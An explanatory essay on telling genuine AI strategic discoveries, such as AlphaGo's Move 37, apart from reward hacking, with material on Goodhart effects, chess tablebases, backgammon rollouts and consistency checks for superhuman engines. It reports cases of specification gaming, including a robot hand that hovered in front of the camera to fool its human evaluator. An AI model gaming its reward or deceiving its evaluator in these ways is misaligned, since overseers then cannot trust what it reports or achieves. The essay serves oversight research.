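# Telling Genuine Strategic Discovery from Exploitation When an AI Departs from Expert Practice

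## The problem: a strange move that scores well

An AI system that learns by maximising a score will sometimes do something that no expert in the field would do. Its strategy may be better than anything the experts had, or it may score well only because the scoring is flawed, and be useless to the people who wanted the task done. These cases can look alike from the outside, and somebody still has to decide whether to adopt the strategy. Much of the evidence on how to decide comes from Go and chess, where centuries of expert practice make departures from it easy to identify, and where programs now play well above the best humans.

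The best-known departure from expert practice is move 37 in the second game of AlphaGo's Go match against Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles. AlphaGo, a program from the Google subsidiary DeepMind, won the match 4–1 in Seoul in March 2016. The move was a shoulder hit, a stone set diagonally above an opponent's stone to press it down towards the edge of the board. In *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu et al., 2026), a collection of first-hand accounts from AI researchers, David Silver of the AlphaGo team says that Go players learn from a young age to make this move only on the third or fourth line from the edge. AlphaGo made it on the fifth. The usual objection to a shoulder hit that high is that it gives the opponent secure territory along the fourth line.

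Silver remembers players wondering whether the human operator had made a mistake. Michael Redmond, a 9-dan professional commentating in English, put the stone on the demonstration board and then moved it somewhere else, according to one participant in the online discussion *What was so great about Move 37*. Marc Lanctot, who watched from DeepMind's London office, recalls that the colleague explaining the game there was taken aback and paused, and that people there were unsure for the next hour or two where the game was going. Quartz's *It’s not a human move* takes its title from a remark by Fan Hui, the European champion whom AlphaGo had beaten five months earlier.

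Lee lost the game, and opinion of the move quickly improved. The same day, Anders Kierulf's *AlphaGo Don't Care* (2016) credited the shoulder hit with making AlphaGo's unconventional moves 13 and 15 work. Lee had thought of AlphaGo as a machine that calculated probabilities until he saw the move. Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo*, a page on the program's history, quotes him as saying, "Surely, AlphaGo is creative." Ten years later, DeepMind's chief executive, Hassabis (2026), called the move decisive in *From games to biology and beyond*, because about a hundred moves later the stone was exactly where AlphaGo needed it. Professionals have since adopted many AI moves that they would once have corrected in a student.

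### How an engine arrives at a move

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19 × 19 grid, and a group of stones that the opponent completely surrounds comes off the board. Whoever controls more of the board at the end wins, after some compensation for the player who moved second (7.5 points in Seoul). In chess, a player wins by trapping the enemy king, and many games end in a draw. Both games are free of luck and hidden information, so every position has a definite result under perfect play, but nobody can look that result up. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) estimates about 35 legal moves per position in chess and 250 in Go, over games of roughly 80 and 150 moves. That gives roughly 10^123 possible sequences in chess and 10^360 in Go.

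AlphaGo is an engine, a program that plays and evaluates positions without working through all of them. To build the version that beat Fan Hui, Silver and colleagues first trained a "policy network" to predict human moves, using 30 million positions from games on an online Go server. It was right 57% of the time on positions it had not seen. They then improved a copy of this network through self-play, in which it played against earlier versions of itself and received a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Finally, they trained a "value network" on 30 million positions from new self-play games to predict which side would win.

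During a game the engine combines these networks with a search, which tries out continuations many thousands of times. At each step the search follows the move *a* in position *s* with the highest total of

Q(s,a) + u(s,a), where u(s,a) is proportional to P(s,a) / (1 + N(s,a)).

P is the probability that the human-trained policy network gives the move, and N is the number of times the search has already tried it. Q is the average evaluation of the positions that the move has led to so far. In AlphaGo, half of each evaluation came from the value network and half from a quick play-out to the end of the game. A move that few humans would consider starts with a tiny bonus u, so the search rarely tries it. If those few visits produce high evaluations, Q rises and the search visits the move more often. The engine then plays the move it has visited most. The engine win rate that commentators now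 show on screen is the evaluation rescaled to a percentage.

After the match, Google reported from AlphaGo's data that a human had a 1 in 10,000 chance of playing Move 37. This widely quoted figure is P, which in the published design comes from the network that imitates people, so it estimates how human the move looks, not how good it is. Google gave the same figure for Lee's move 78 in the fourth game, the move that beat AlphaGo. AlphaGo chose Move 37 because of its evaluation, which Bailey points out in *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?* must have been very high to overcome so low a starting probability.

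AlphaGo's value network learned from games that AlphaGo's own policy played against itself, so it estimates who would win if players like AlphaGo continued from the current position. Perfect players might get a different result. If both sides in self-play share a weakness, neither may ever take advantage of it, and the estimate will not reflect it. In one game from FAR AI's *Adversarial policies in Go*, the engine KataGo estimated its chance of winning at 91% at move 248. Twenty-five moves later, its opponent captured a large group of its stones, and KataGo lost.

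Most recent studies of Go judge move quality with KataGo, an open-source program far stronger than any human. Lantz's *Go Lives* describes a 2026 exhibition match in which the Korean champion Shin Jinseo beat it 2–1, but Shin had a two-stone handicap, worth roughly one extra move at the start. According to AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019), KataGo would have made one other exchange before playing Move 37. In *What was so great about Move 37*, KataGo's main developer reports that modern engines' evaluations of the position change little over that stretch of the game, that Lee's reply was fine, and that AlphaGo had other moves about as good. A recent KataGo network gives the move a probability of about 25% before any search, though this is not comparable with AlphaGo's 1 in 10,000 because KataGo's network learned from self-play. So the move was good, but probably not decisive.

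### A block turned upside down

In 2017, Popov and colleagues at DeepMind wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. They rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face, measured while the arm was not touching the block. The arm earned the reward by flipping the red block upside down, which raised the bottom face and was easier than picking up the block and placing it on the blue one.

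*Specification gaming*, a DeepMind post by Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), uses the flipped block as its leading example of behaviour that satisfies the letter of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. It then compares the block with Move 37, since in both cases a learning system found a high-scoring solution that its designers had not expected. A diagram in the post places the flipped block at the "undesirable" end of a spectrum and Move 37 at the "desirable" end, and the post says of the solutions along it that "we don't have an objective way to distinguish between them."

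Cases along this spectrum differ in how correct the task specification is. A surprising solution is welcome if the designers specified the right thing and a cheat if they didn't. This account seems right, but it gives little help in classifying a new case, because the surprising solution is often the first sign that the specification was wrong.

The flipped block is an easy case for a different reason, because anyone can look at the table and see, without knowing the reward, that the red block is not on the blue one. If the designers had been able to see only the reward, they would have mistaken the flip for a success. There was nothing comparable to look at for Move 37. The case for it depended on the reward in Go, winning, also being what the designers wanted, and on AlphaGo's ability to tell which moves win.

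Better algorithms make it harder to tell discoveries from exploits. Krakovna and colleagues note that when a specification is slightly wrong, a very good learner may find an intricate solution that exploits the error, while a weaker learner would miss it and settle for something closer to what the designers meant. A system's strength is therefore a reason to expect both discoveries and exploits.

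### Discovery, exploitation and opponent-specific play

The *overseer* is the person or institution that must decide whether to trust, adopt or reward an AI's strategy. Andrulis, Meyer and colleagues (2020), in *Domain-Level Explainability*, describe an expert in this position, who has to delegate something important to the AI without being able to verify its suggestion completely. A *strategic discovery* is an unorthodox strategy that achieves what the overseer wants better than expert practice does. *Exploitation*, also called reward hacking or specification gaming, is scoring well because of a flaw in the objective, the environment or the judge, without achieving what the overseer wants.

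Dharna and colleagues divide reward hacking into cases where the reward is flawed and cases where the environment is, and they admit that the boundary is fuzzy. It helps to list the judge separately, since the repair is different. Krakovna and colleagues have an example of each:

- **Objective.** In the boat-racing game Coast Runners, an agent that got extra reward for hitting green blocks along the track went round in circles hitting the same blocks, and never mind the race. The designers have to change what they reward.
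- **Environment.** A simulated robot that was supposed to learn to walk hooked its legs together and slid along the ground, thanks to a bug in the simulated physics. Here the simulator needs fixing.
- **Judge.** A robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object hovered between the object and the camera, so that the human evaluator thought it had succeeded. The evaluator needs a better view, or another way of checking.

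An opponent-specific strategy wins because of weaknesses in particular opponents and fails against one who responds well. Husna (2024), in *Analysing KataGo*, cites programs that Wang and colleagues trained specifically to beat KataGo. These programs win over 99% of games when KataGo plays without search. The wins are valid under the rules, but it would be a mistake to infer from them that the strategy is good in general.

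It is sometimes unclear how much it matters that a strange move works only because opponents respond badly. Diplodocus, Meta's program for the board game Diplomacy, tended to open as Germany with a strong navy, which left its western border exposed to France. Markus Zijlstra, an expert player whose account Dharna and colleagues collected, says that most French players never attacked because they did not see a naval Germany as a threat. The opening depended on that mistake. Zijlstra nevertheless suspects that experienced players would improve their average results by copying it, which may be true as long as French players continue not to attack.

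An *artifact* is a feature of an AI's play that comes from how it was trained or tested and not from what makes play good. AlphaGo's reward was the same for a win by half a point as for a win by fifty, so its training didn't reward keeping spare points once it was ahead. The moves that give up points in a won game are artifacts. AlphaGo still wins after playing them, but a student who copied them would learn nothing about how to get ahead.

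### Why neither the experts nor the score can settle it

Expert disapproval reflects how far a move is from expert practice, and both brilliant moves and blunders are far from it. The experts who objected to Move 37 also objected, in the same week, to moves that deserved it. Google's *AlphaGo’s ultimate challenge* (2016), a running log of the match, records that the commentators considered AlphaGo's move 79 in the fourth game a mistake, and AlphaGo lost that game. In the fifth game, Redmond thought move 48 looked like a similar mistake, and Google's own summary left open whether one of AlphaGo's early moves that day was an error or a good new idea. AlphaGo won, but the win doesn't show who was right about the move.

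The experts' rules have reasons behind them. Poker professionals long avoided "overbets", bets much larger than the pot, because weak players make them for no good reason. Then in 2017 the program Libratus beat top professionals while betting this way. Noam Brown, who led its development, explains in Dharna and colleagues' collection that overbetting works in the right spots and with the right balance of strong and weak hands. The old rule was a fair summary of how overbets turn out when people make them badly, and before Libratus there were few examples of overbets made well.

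A high score cannot show whether the scoring rule is flawed, and the flipped block scored well under a flawed rule. Even when the score is beyond dispute, as with a won game of Go, it reflects a hundred or so moves by each side and doesn't show how much any one of them contributed. Yoo Changhyuk, a 9-dan commentator, attributed Lee's defeat in the second game to mistakes Lee made late in the game, when he was short of time. If he is right, we can learn little about move 37 from the result.

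An overseer therefore needs a further check that is independent of the system being checked. In *Stonefight at the Goke Corral*, Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist who studies the quality of chess play, notes that expert commentary on the second game had Lee ahead for several stretches after the shoulder hit, while AlphaGo's own evaluation reportedly showed a steady advantage for AlphaGo. He then asks "whom could we ask now to verify the human-commentator opinions" besides AlphaGo. AlphaGo's win rate could not serve as a check on Move 37, because AlphaGo chose the move based on that same evaluation. The commentators were independent, but during the game they could not tell who was ahead, as the American Go E-Journal reported that day. KataGo, which came later, was stronger than either and had different makers. But it had also learned largely by self-play, so it could share a blind spot with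 AlphaGo, and its agreement is somewhat weaker evidence than agreement from a judge that had learned the game another way.

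## When a high score is evidence of a good strategy

The rules of Go define winning completely, and winning is what AlphaGo's designers wanted. A strategy that wins more games is therefore better at what they intended. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) gives this as the reason Move 37 could be trusted, arguing that the move was very good "because the reward in Go is perfectly specified."

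Success is harder to define in most tasks. In the computer war game StarCraft, winning is fairly well defined, but people may also want a program to win without clicking faster than a human could, and may forget to include that in the reward. For holding a conversation or operating a computer, it is hard to write down a reward that matches everything people want. If an AI trained on such a reward adopts a strategy that its overseer cannot follow, the strategy may be a good one that humans never discovered, or it may be a bad one that the reward overrates because it is so unlike the behaviour the reward was built to assess. Farquhar and colleagues warn against assuming that people will notice this situation or be able to tell which explanation is right.

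Unfamiliarity is what makes the decision hard. A strategy that humans never discovered is bound to be unfamiliar, and a reward is most likely to be wrong about unfamiliar strategies. The usual remedy for reward hacking, which is to notice the bad behaviour and change the reward, depends on somebody noticing. Farquhar and colleagues picture a spotlight that covers the strategies human experts can understand, and they take AlphaGo as proof that reinforcement learning will not stay inside it. (Their training method, MONA, keeps an AI inside the spotlight, which means giving up any good strategies outside it.)

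Even in Go, a perfect reward doesn't guarantee that an engine is right about which moves win. KataGo, for example, lost a game it had rated as nearly won. Over many games, an engine that makes such errors will lose more often, provided its opponents know how to exploit them. AlphaGo's results are therefore better evidence for its play as a whole than its estimated win rate is for any single move.

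### Choosing the highest scorer

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, write the score of a strategy as

U = V + X,

where V is its true value to the overseer and X is the error in the score. An AI that searches for high U will find strategies with high V, high X or both. This is the mechanism behind Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart and best known in the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

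Selection inflates scores even when each score is right on average. Smith and Winkler (2006) show in *The Optimizer's Curse* that a decision maker who picks the option with the highest estimated value should expect it to be worth less than estimated. In their simplest example, which Ben-Haim (2019) works through in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, three options are all worth zero, and the estimates have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates is 0.85 on average. With ten such options it is 1.54, and with a million it would be nearly 4.9.

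The effect is smaller when the options differ in true value, because the best one is then more likely to score highest. It is also smaller when the errors are shared, since an error that raises every score equally doesn't affect the choice. Strange strategies probably benefit less from shared errors, because a mistake about a strategy unlike any other is unlikely to raise a conventional rival's score by the same amount.

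Smith and Winkler recommend treating each score as noisy evidence and using Bayes' rule to move it towards the value expected beforehand. This removes the bias if the prior expectations are right. Ben-Haim objects that somebody has to supply those expectations. For a strategy that no human has tried, the prior expectation is what the overseer and the AI disagree about.

None of this means that the highest scorer is a bad choice. It may still be the best option available, only not as good as it looks. Whether searching harder keeps paying off depends on how common very large errors are. Kwa and colleagues consider only the strategies that score above some threshold, and ask what happens to their average true value as the threshold rises. They assume that error and true value are independent:

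- **Light-tailed error.** If the chance of a large error falls off faster than exponentially, and there is no upper limit on true value, the average true value of the selected strategies grows without limit. Harder selection keeps helping.
- **Heavy-tailed error.** If very large errors are sufficiently more common than very large true values, the average true value of the selected strategies tends towards the average over all strategies. In the limit, the overseer might as well have picked one at random.

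In the heavy-tailed case, an extreme score could come from an extreme true value or an extreme error, and extreme errors are much more common. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) shows that with some heavy-tailed errors, score and true value become negatively correlated among the top scorers, so an even higher score predicts a lower true value. The paper also derives a rough limit on how selective one should be when errors are not well behaved. If the overall correlation between score and true value is ρ, selecting a smaller fraction than √(1/ρ² − 1) can be counterproductive. A correlation of 0.99 justifies selecting only the top 14%. Selecting the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995, and an AI that tries a million strategies and keeps one is far more selective than that.

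Kwa and colleagues checked whether the scores were heavy-tailed in two reward models, which are networks trained to score a chatbot's answers as a human would. The scores looked mostly light-tailed, and a deliberate search for text with extreme scores found only modest gains, which is mildly reassuring about those two models. The flipped Lego block looks more like the heavy-tailed case, because the error is small for most of the arm's movements but enormous for one, and training steers the arm toward that one.

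The assumption of independence is also doubtful, as Kwa and colleagues admit. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops it and lets the size of the error depend on the true value. With heavy-tailed errors, a very high score is still much more likely to come from a large error than from a high true value. Without independence, the problem can also get worse. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case where the error averages zero at every level of true value, but selecting more strongly for high scores drives the true value down without limit.

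### What a check is worth

Suppose an AI produces 10,000 unorthodox strategies. One in 100 is better than expert practice, and five in 100 exploit a flaw in the scoring. Both kinds score high, and the rest score low. These numbers are invented to illustrate what an overseer gains from a check.

Of the 600 high scorers, 100 are discoveries and 500 are exploits. A high score therefore raises the probability that a strategy is a discovery from 1% to about 17%, but a high scorer is still more likely to be an exploit.

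Now the overseer applies a check that 90% of discoveries and 10% of exploits pass. This leaves 90 discoveries and 50 exploits, so a strategy that passes has a 64% chance of being a discovery. A second check with the same pass rates leaves 81 discoveries and 5 exploits, which raises the chance to 94%. This assumes the two checks are independent, meaning that an exploit that passed the first check is no more likely than any other exploit to pass the second, and likewise for discoveries.

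| Evidence | Discoveries left | Exploits left | Chance of a discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| High score only | 100 | 500 | 17% |
| One check passed | 90 | 50 | 64% |
| Two independent checks passed | 81 | 5 | 94% |
| Two checks passed, same flaw in both | 90 | 50 | 64% |

The last row is the worrying case. If the second check has the same flaw as the first, the same 50 exploits pass again and the overseer learns nothing, even if the second check is just as accurate as the first when used alone. Partial overlap gives a result in between. If half of the 50 surviving exploits and 90% of the surviving discoveries pass the second check, the probability that a strategy passing both checks is a discovery is 76%.

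The odds that a strategy is a discovery rather than an exploit start at 1:5. Each independent check it passes multiplies those odds by the pass rate for discoveries divided by the pass rate for exploits. Here that ratio is 90/10, or 9, so the odds rise to 9:5 after one check and 81:5 after two. If 99% of discoveries pass a check but 90% of exploits do too, passing it multiplies the odds by only 1.1. Experts' first reactions may be similarly uninformative. If experts reject 95% of discoveries and 95% of exploits, the ratio is 1, and their rejection shouldn't change the overseer's estimate.

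In practice, nobody knows the starting odds. If there were 50 exploits for every discovery instead of five, the same two independent checks would make the overseer only 62% confident that the strategy was a discovery. This is one reason to specify the objective well even when good checks are available, since a well-specified objective leaves fewer exploits to find.

Checks also become less reliable if people use them as targets. Suppose an exploit comes in ten versions, each with an independent 10% chance of passing. If the overseer lets the AI submit versions until one passes, the exploit gets through about 65% of the time. The check is then part of the score, so the selection argument applies to it too.

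### Can an artifact be worth having?

We have so far treated every high-scoring strategy as either a discovery or an exploit. The philosopher Buckner (2020) argues in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* that some of what neural networks detect can't be simply divided into real and spurious. He starts from adversarial examples, which are inputs altered so that a network misclassifies them but people do not. In the best-known one, a change too small for people to see makes a network label a panda as a gibbon with 99.3% confidence.

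In 2019, Ilyas and colleagues trained new networks only on altered images, using labels that looked wrong to people, and these networks classified ordinary photographs well. The alterations must therefore contain patterns that people cannot see but that help predict what is in a normal picture. Many researchers had assumed that networks fooled by such alterations had learned meaningless noise from their training images. Buckner wonders whether sensitivity to patterns that people cannot see also helps networks predict how proteins fold, or see strategies that span a whole Go board.

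A pattern that predicts well may still be what Buckner calls an artifact, a product of how a system processes its input. A lens flare in a photograph helps locate the light source, but there was no flare in the scene. Buckner used to get a visual migraine aura when he cycled through a particular German forest in bright sun. The aura predicted the forest perfectly but wasn't a feature of it. But a pattern isn't an artifact just because we can't see it. Some birds have an extra type of colour receptor, so plumage that looks dull to us may be vivid to them.

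Whether an artifact is useful depends on the purpose. AlphaGo tended to give up points in games it had effectively won. A student has no reason to copy this habit, but a spectator could use it as a sign that AlphaGo's estimated chance of winning was high.

The best evidence against treating the invisible patterns as real comes from Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*. They reasoned that a truly useful pattern should help a network however the network learns. They built one set of images containing only the patterns people cannot see, and another containing only patterns that survive adversarial attack, which tend to look meaningful to people. They trained networks on each set in four ways and compared the results with training on the original images. On one standard dataset, networks trained on the invisible patterns reached 65% of the original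 images' accuracy under ordinary training with labels, but only 14% when they learned by restoring noisy images. Networks trained on the visible patterns reached 88% and 86%. Li and colleagues conclude that the invisible patterns are shortcuts that work for one style of training.

Different networks fall for the same adversarial examples, which had seemed to be a sign that the patterns behind them are real. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) offers another explanation. A network often represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features overlap and a change to one disturbs others. Networks trained on similar data develop similar overlaps. In the paper's synthetic experiments, the share of attacks that carried over from one network to another rose from 5% to 98% as the networks' internal arrangements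 converged. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) suggests that this overlap may be the main cause of adversarial examples, while Stevinson and colleagues more cautiously present it as one sufficient cause among several. Two networks can therefore agree because they compress similar data in similar ways, and an overseer who counts them as two independent checks will be overconfident.

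I̶t̶ is still possible to defend Buckner against Li and colleagues.

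## Checks against proven answers, simulation and consistency

Two engines that agree about a strange move may both be wrong for the same reason. In parts of some games, a proof can show whether the move is correct without relying on either engine. Elsewhere, an overseer can play a position out many times with random dice, or look for contradictions in the engine's evaluations. None of these checks requires an expert's opinion or a strong opponent, but each covers only a small part of real play.

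### Solving chess backwards

A chess tablebase lists the result of every position with a given set of pieces, assuming perfect play by both sides. The program that builds one starts from the end of the game. For king and queen against king, it works like this:

1. List every legal arrangement of the three pieces, with either side to move. There are about 40,000 arrangements if rotations and reflections of the board count as one.
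2. Mark the positions where Black is already checkmated.
3. Mark as won every position where White can move to a marked position.
4. Mark as lost for Black every position where all of Black's legal moves lead to a marked position.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until there is nothing new to mark. Whatever is left is a draw.

A tablebase is computed from the rules of chess alone, so it can't inherit a blind spot from self-play or human theory. It can still have bugs. Müller and Haworth (2013) mention in *Rook versus Bishop* that the first six-piece table had a few errors in rare positions. Builders therefore run a second program that checks each entry against the entries for the positions one move away.

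Each extra piece multiplies the number of positions by about 60. *7-piece Syzygy tablebases are complete*, a 2018 post by revoof on the chess site Lichess, announced the first free table for all seven-piece positions, which covers about 424 trillion positions. Chess starts with 32 pieces, so no tablebase can show whether a strange opening move is sound.

### Verdicts that tablebases overturned

In 1851, Josef Kling and Bernhard Horwitz published a defensive position in which they thought a king and knight could hold out against a king and two bishops. Most players accepted this for more than a century. In 1981, the English master Jonathan Speelman still listed the position as unresolved but "probably a draw", according to a note for programmers of the chess engine Stockfish in NextChessMove's *Rewrite KBBKN endgame*.

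That same year, Ken Thompson of Bell Laboratories, who had designed the Unix operating system and the champion chess computer Belle, became interested in using Belle to study endgames. *A Prophecy Fulfilled*, in the endgame magazine EG, recounts that two years later he wrote to the magazine's editor, John Roycroft, to ask which five-piece ending to examine. Roycroft had no doubt which one to suggest. *Multilinear Algebra and Chess Endgames* (Stiller 1996) notes that he had already questioned the 1851 analysis in print. Thompson's table showed that the bishops generally win, and a second, independent computer analysis gave the same result. White wins from Kling and Horwitz's position in 45 moves, and some other positions take 66.

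Some of these wins conflicted with the rule that a player may claim a draw after fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move. In the late 1980s, the world chess federation raised the limit to 75 moves for two bishops against a knight and for five other endings. Tablebases kept revealing longer wins, and in 1992 the federation restored the fifty-move limit for all endings. Some positions that older tables list as won are therefore draws in a tournament. Those tables are correct for chess without the fifty-move rule, which shows that a proof can be valid but address the wrong objective.

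Other expert verdicts also proved wrong. The belief that a queen can't generally beat two bishops dates back to 1634, according to Stiller, and lasted until Thompson found wins of up to 71 moves. Around 1900, the Latvian player Friedrich Amelung claimed that a rook and bishop almost always beat two knights. Max Euwe, a former world champion, rejected this in 1940. Tablebases show that the rook and bishop win about 95% of the time, though it can take more than 200 moves. Müller had himself written many times that a certain rook-against-bishop position was a fortress, a set-up the attacker can't break, but White can win it, partly by a surprising exchange of pawns.

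In most of these errors, experts called a position drawn when it was won. That makes sense, because others can test the moves behind a claimed win, while a claimed draw may only mean that nobody has found the win yet. Experts sometimes made the opposite error, such as thinking that a queen and two pawns on neighbouring files at the edge of the board would beat a lone queen. The defender can usually draw if the king is well placed. Müller and Haworth also stress that computers very seldom overturn a major verdict. So an expert who says a long, strange plan can't work deserves some scepticism, but endgame theory as a whole held up well.

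A tablebase proves that a plan works but does not show why. Stiller reports that people found Thompson's winning procedures quite hard to understand even with the full solution available.

### How a superhuman engine does against the truth

Tablebases can also test the engines. Leela Chess Zero is an open-source program that plays chess far better than any human and follows the design of AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo. In *On the Road to Perfection*, Haque, Wei and Müller (2022) gave Leela the positions where a mistake was possible from nine endings with three or four pieces. They counted a move as a mistake if it turned a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss, but not if it only delayed a win.

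The six four-piece endings supplied 20.6 million positions. When Leela played its network's first choice, it made 47,581 mistakes, or about 1 in 430 positions. A small search of 400 trial continuations per move cut this to 714, or about 1 in 29,000. In the three-piece endings, Leela made no mistakes with the same search.

The network made mistakes more often in kinds of position that were rare within an ending. Only 3.4% of the queen-against-rook positions were draws, for instance, and without search the network played a losing move in 2% of those, while it gave up the win in only about 0.15% of won positions. A strange strategy is likely to lead to unusual positions, so an engine's average error rate probably understates how often it errs there.

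Some mistakes also came with high confidence. In one position, two king moves won and a third only drew. Leela's network rated the drawing move highest, at 0.91 on a scale from −1 (certain loss) to 1 (certain win), while the higher-rated winning move got 0.85. Leela kept choosing the drawing move until it had searched about 12,000 continuations.

*Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero* (Sadmine, Husna and Müller, 2023) extended the comparison to Stockfish and to a 1% sample of positions from six five-piece endings, mostly without search. Stockfish's network erred in 1.47% of winning positions and 1.67% of drawn ones, and Leela's in 1.32% and 1.07%. Some of the errors were elementary. With a queen and rook against a single pawn, 87% of the Stockfish network's mistakes came when the pawn was under attack, and human players would normally take it. Search removed most of the mistakes in the four endings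 where Sadmine and colleagues tried it.

A forced checkmate is a proven answer however many pieces are on the board, because a program can check every possible defence. *Impartial Games* (2022) describes a game against Stockfish in which Leela overlooked a forced mate in five moves. A traditional engine, which searches more evenly, would typically find such a mate almost at once. In *Chess AI* (2021), Leela examined 60 million positions arising from a famously hard puzzle without finding the forced mate. It devoted 92.5% of that search to one capture and only 7.4% to the check that starts the solution, partly because its network had initially given the check a low probability. The same search formula nearly kept AlphaGo from considering Move 37. An overseer who reviews only the moves an engine proposes would never notice that it had missed a good strange move like this check.

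### Checkers and Othello

Researchers have solved a few whole games from the starting position. Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues at the University of Alberta announced in 2007 that checkers, which has about 5 × 10^20 possible positions, is a draw with perfect play. They built tables backwards for every position with up to ten pieces, then searched forwards from the start until every line that mattered reached a known result. An engine's evaluations helped decide where to search first, but the proof doesn't depend on them. (Machine-checked proofs in mathematics work in a similar way, since it doesn't matter how anyone came up with the steps.)

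In *Othello is Solved*, Takizawa (2023) proved by computer that Othello, which has about 10^28 possible positions, is also a draw with perfect play. Takizawa published one perfect game, along with software that is guaranteed at least a draw against anyone who departs from it.

Strong players of both games had expected a draw, and the proofs confirmed this main belief, though not everything else they believed. A proof that the starting position is drawn covers the replies needed to hold the draw. It needn't give the best move in a position that only bad play could reach.

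Proven results also don't distinguish between moves that lead to the same outcome under perfect play. If five opening moves all keep the draw, they rank equally, even if nearly every opponent makes mistakes against one of them. For an overseer who wants to win games against fallible people, exact checks are therefore better for ruling out a bad strategy than for picking the best of several sound ones.

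### Rolling the dice in backgammon

In backgammon, two players each move fifteen checkers around a board of 24 points according to the roll of two dice. A player who lands on an opponent's lone checker sends it back to the start. In the 1980s, experts who opened with a roll of 2-1, 4-1 or 5-1 usually used the 1 to "slot", moving a lone checker from their six-point to their five-point. The five-point is valuable, and a second checker could secure it on the next turn, but the opponent could land on the lone checker first with 15 of the 36 possible rolls.

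TD-Gammon, which Gerald Tesauro developed at IBM in the early 1990s, learned backgammon by self-play. It preferred instead to use the 1 to separate the two checkers farthest from home, a less aggressive play known as splitting. By then, TD-Gammon played nearly as well as the best humans. One version lost a 40-game match to Bill Robertie, a former world champion, by one point.

Players tested the two openings with rollouts. In a rollout, a program plays the same position to the end many times with fresh dice, and the average result estimates what the position is worth. The accuracy of that average depends on its standard error,

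SE = s / √n,

where s is the standard deviation of a single game's result and n is the number of games. Suppose each game wins or loses one point, so that s is about 1. After 100 games, the standard error is 0.1 points. After 10,000 it is 0.01, and halving it again would take 40,000.

Suppose splitting scores 0.04 points per game better than slotting. The standard error of a difference between two independent rollouts is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors. With 100 games each, that is 0.14, so a gap of 0.04 could easily be luck. With 10,000 games each, it is 0.014, and luck alone would produce a gap of 0.04 or more only about once in 200 comparisons. Opening plays often differ by a few hundredths of a point, which a human could hardly detect from a lifetime of tournament games.

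Playing more games averages out the luck but doesn't correct the program's errors. Suppose splitting really is 0.04 points better, but it leads to positions that the program plays badly, so that side loses 0.06 points a game. The rollout will then settle on −0.02, and a million games will only make the wrong answer look more certain. If the program plays both sides equally badly, much of the error cancels out, which is why rollouts by imperfect programs are often useful. The errors skew the result when one side's position is harder for the program to play. Early backgammon programs were notoriously poor at the "back game", in which a player holds points deep in the opponent's territory and waits for a late shot, and their rollouts undervalued it.

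TD-Gammon's rollouts favoured splitting, but this was fairly weak evidence because the same program had proposed the play and played out the games. Strong players also tried splitting in tournaments and did well, which strengthened the case. In 1995, Tesauro reported that slotting had almost disappeared from expert play with these rolls. Later and stronger programs still rate splitting higher with 4-1 and 5-1. With 2-1 they rate the two plays about equal, so experts who stopped slotting with all three rolls gave up one good play along with two slightly inferior ones. These programs also learned largely by self-play, so their ratings are not fully independent of TD-Gammon's.

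Backgammon players face the same opening rolls again and again, so it was worth simulating thousands of games to evaluate them. That effort is harder to justify for most middle-game positions, which never recur. Rollouts also need a simulator that implements the rules exactly, which is easy for backgammon. The robot that learned to slide along the ground with its legs hooked together exploited a fault in its simulator, and more rollouts in that simulator would not have exposed the fault.

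### Equal positions must get equal evaluations

A tester can catch some of an engine's errors without knowing the right answer. If a chess position has no pawns and neither side can castle, rotating the board by 90 degrees doesn't change who should win. An engine that evaluates the two versions differently must be wrong about at least one of them.

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, turned this idea into a general test. They look for a relation between inputs that forces a relation between the true answers, and then check whether the system's answers respect it. For chess they used four rules:

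- **Board transformations.** Rotating or reflecting a position without pawns or castling should not change its evaluation.
- **Mirroring.** Swapping the two sides' pieces and the player to move should leave that player's chances the same.
- **Forced moves.** If a player has only one legal move, playing it should not change the evaluation.
- **Recommended moves.** Playing the move that the engine itself considers best should hardly change it either.

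They ran Leela on 400,000 positions from a database of games. For the first rule, they used 200,000 artificial positions, because master games rarely reach positions without pawns. Leela searched 400 continuations per evaluation, enough for superhuman play. Its evaluations run from −1 to 1, so a difference of 0.5 is a quarter of the range.

| Check | Differ by more than 0.05 | More than 0.25 | More than 0.5 |
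|---|---|---|---|
| Board transformations | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Recommended moves | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Forced moves | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Mirroring | 0.4% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |

Large failures were rare, but some were extreme. In a position from a master game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move. After that move, its estimate fell to 0%, because the move allowed White to force mate. The low failure rate for mirroring is probably less impressive than it looks. Leela's network always receives the board from the viewpoint of the player to move, so mirroring a position gives the network almost identical inputs, and it passes the test more or less by design.

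When Leela searched eight times as many continuations, the number of failures fell by a factor of only 3 to 6.6. A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly alters the positions that produced the largest contradictions, found up to nine times as many failures as random sampling at some levels of severity. A low failure rate on randomly chosen positions is therefore weak evidence about the worst positions. Stockfish also failed every type of check in some positions, but its evaluations use a different scale, so its failure rates can't be compared with Leela's.

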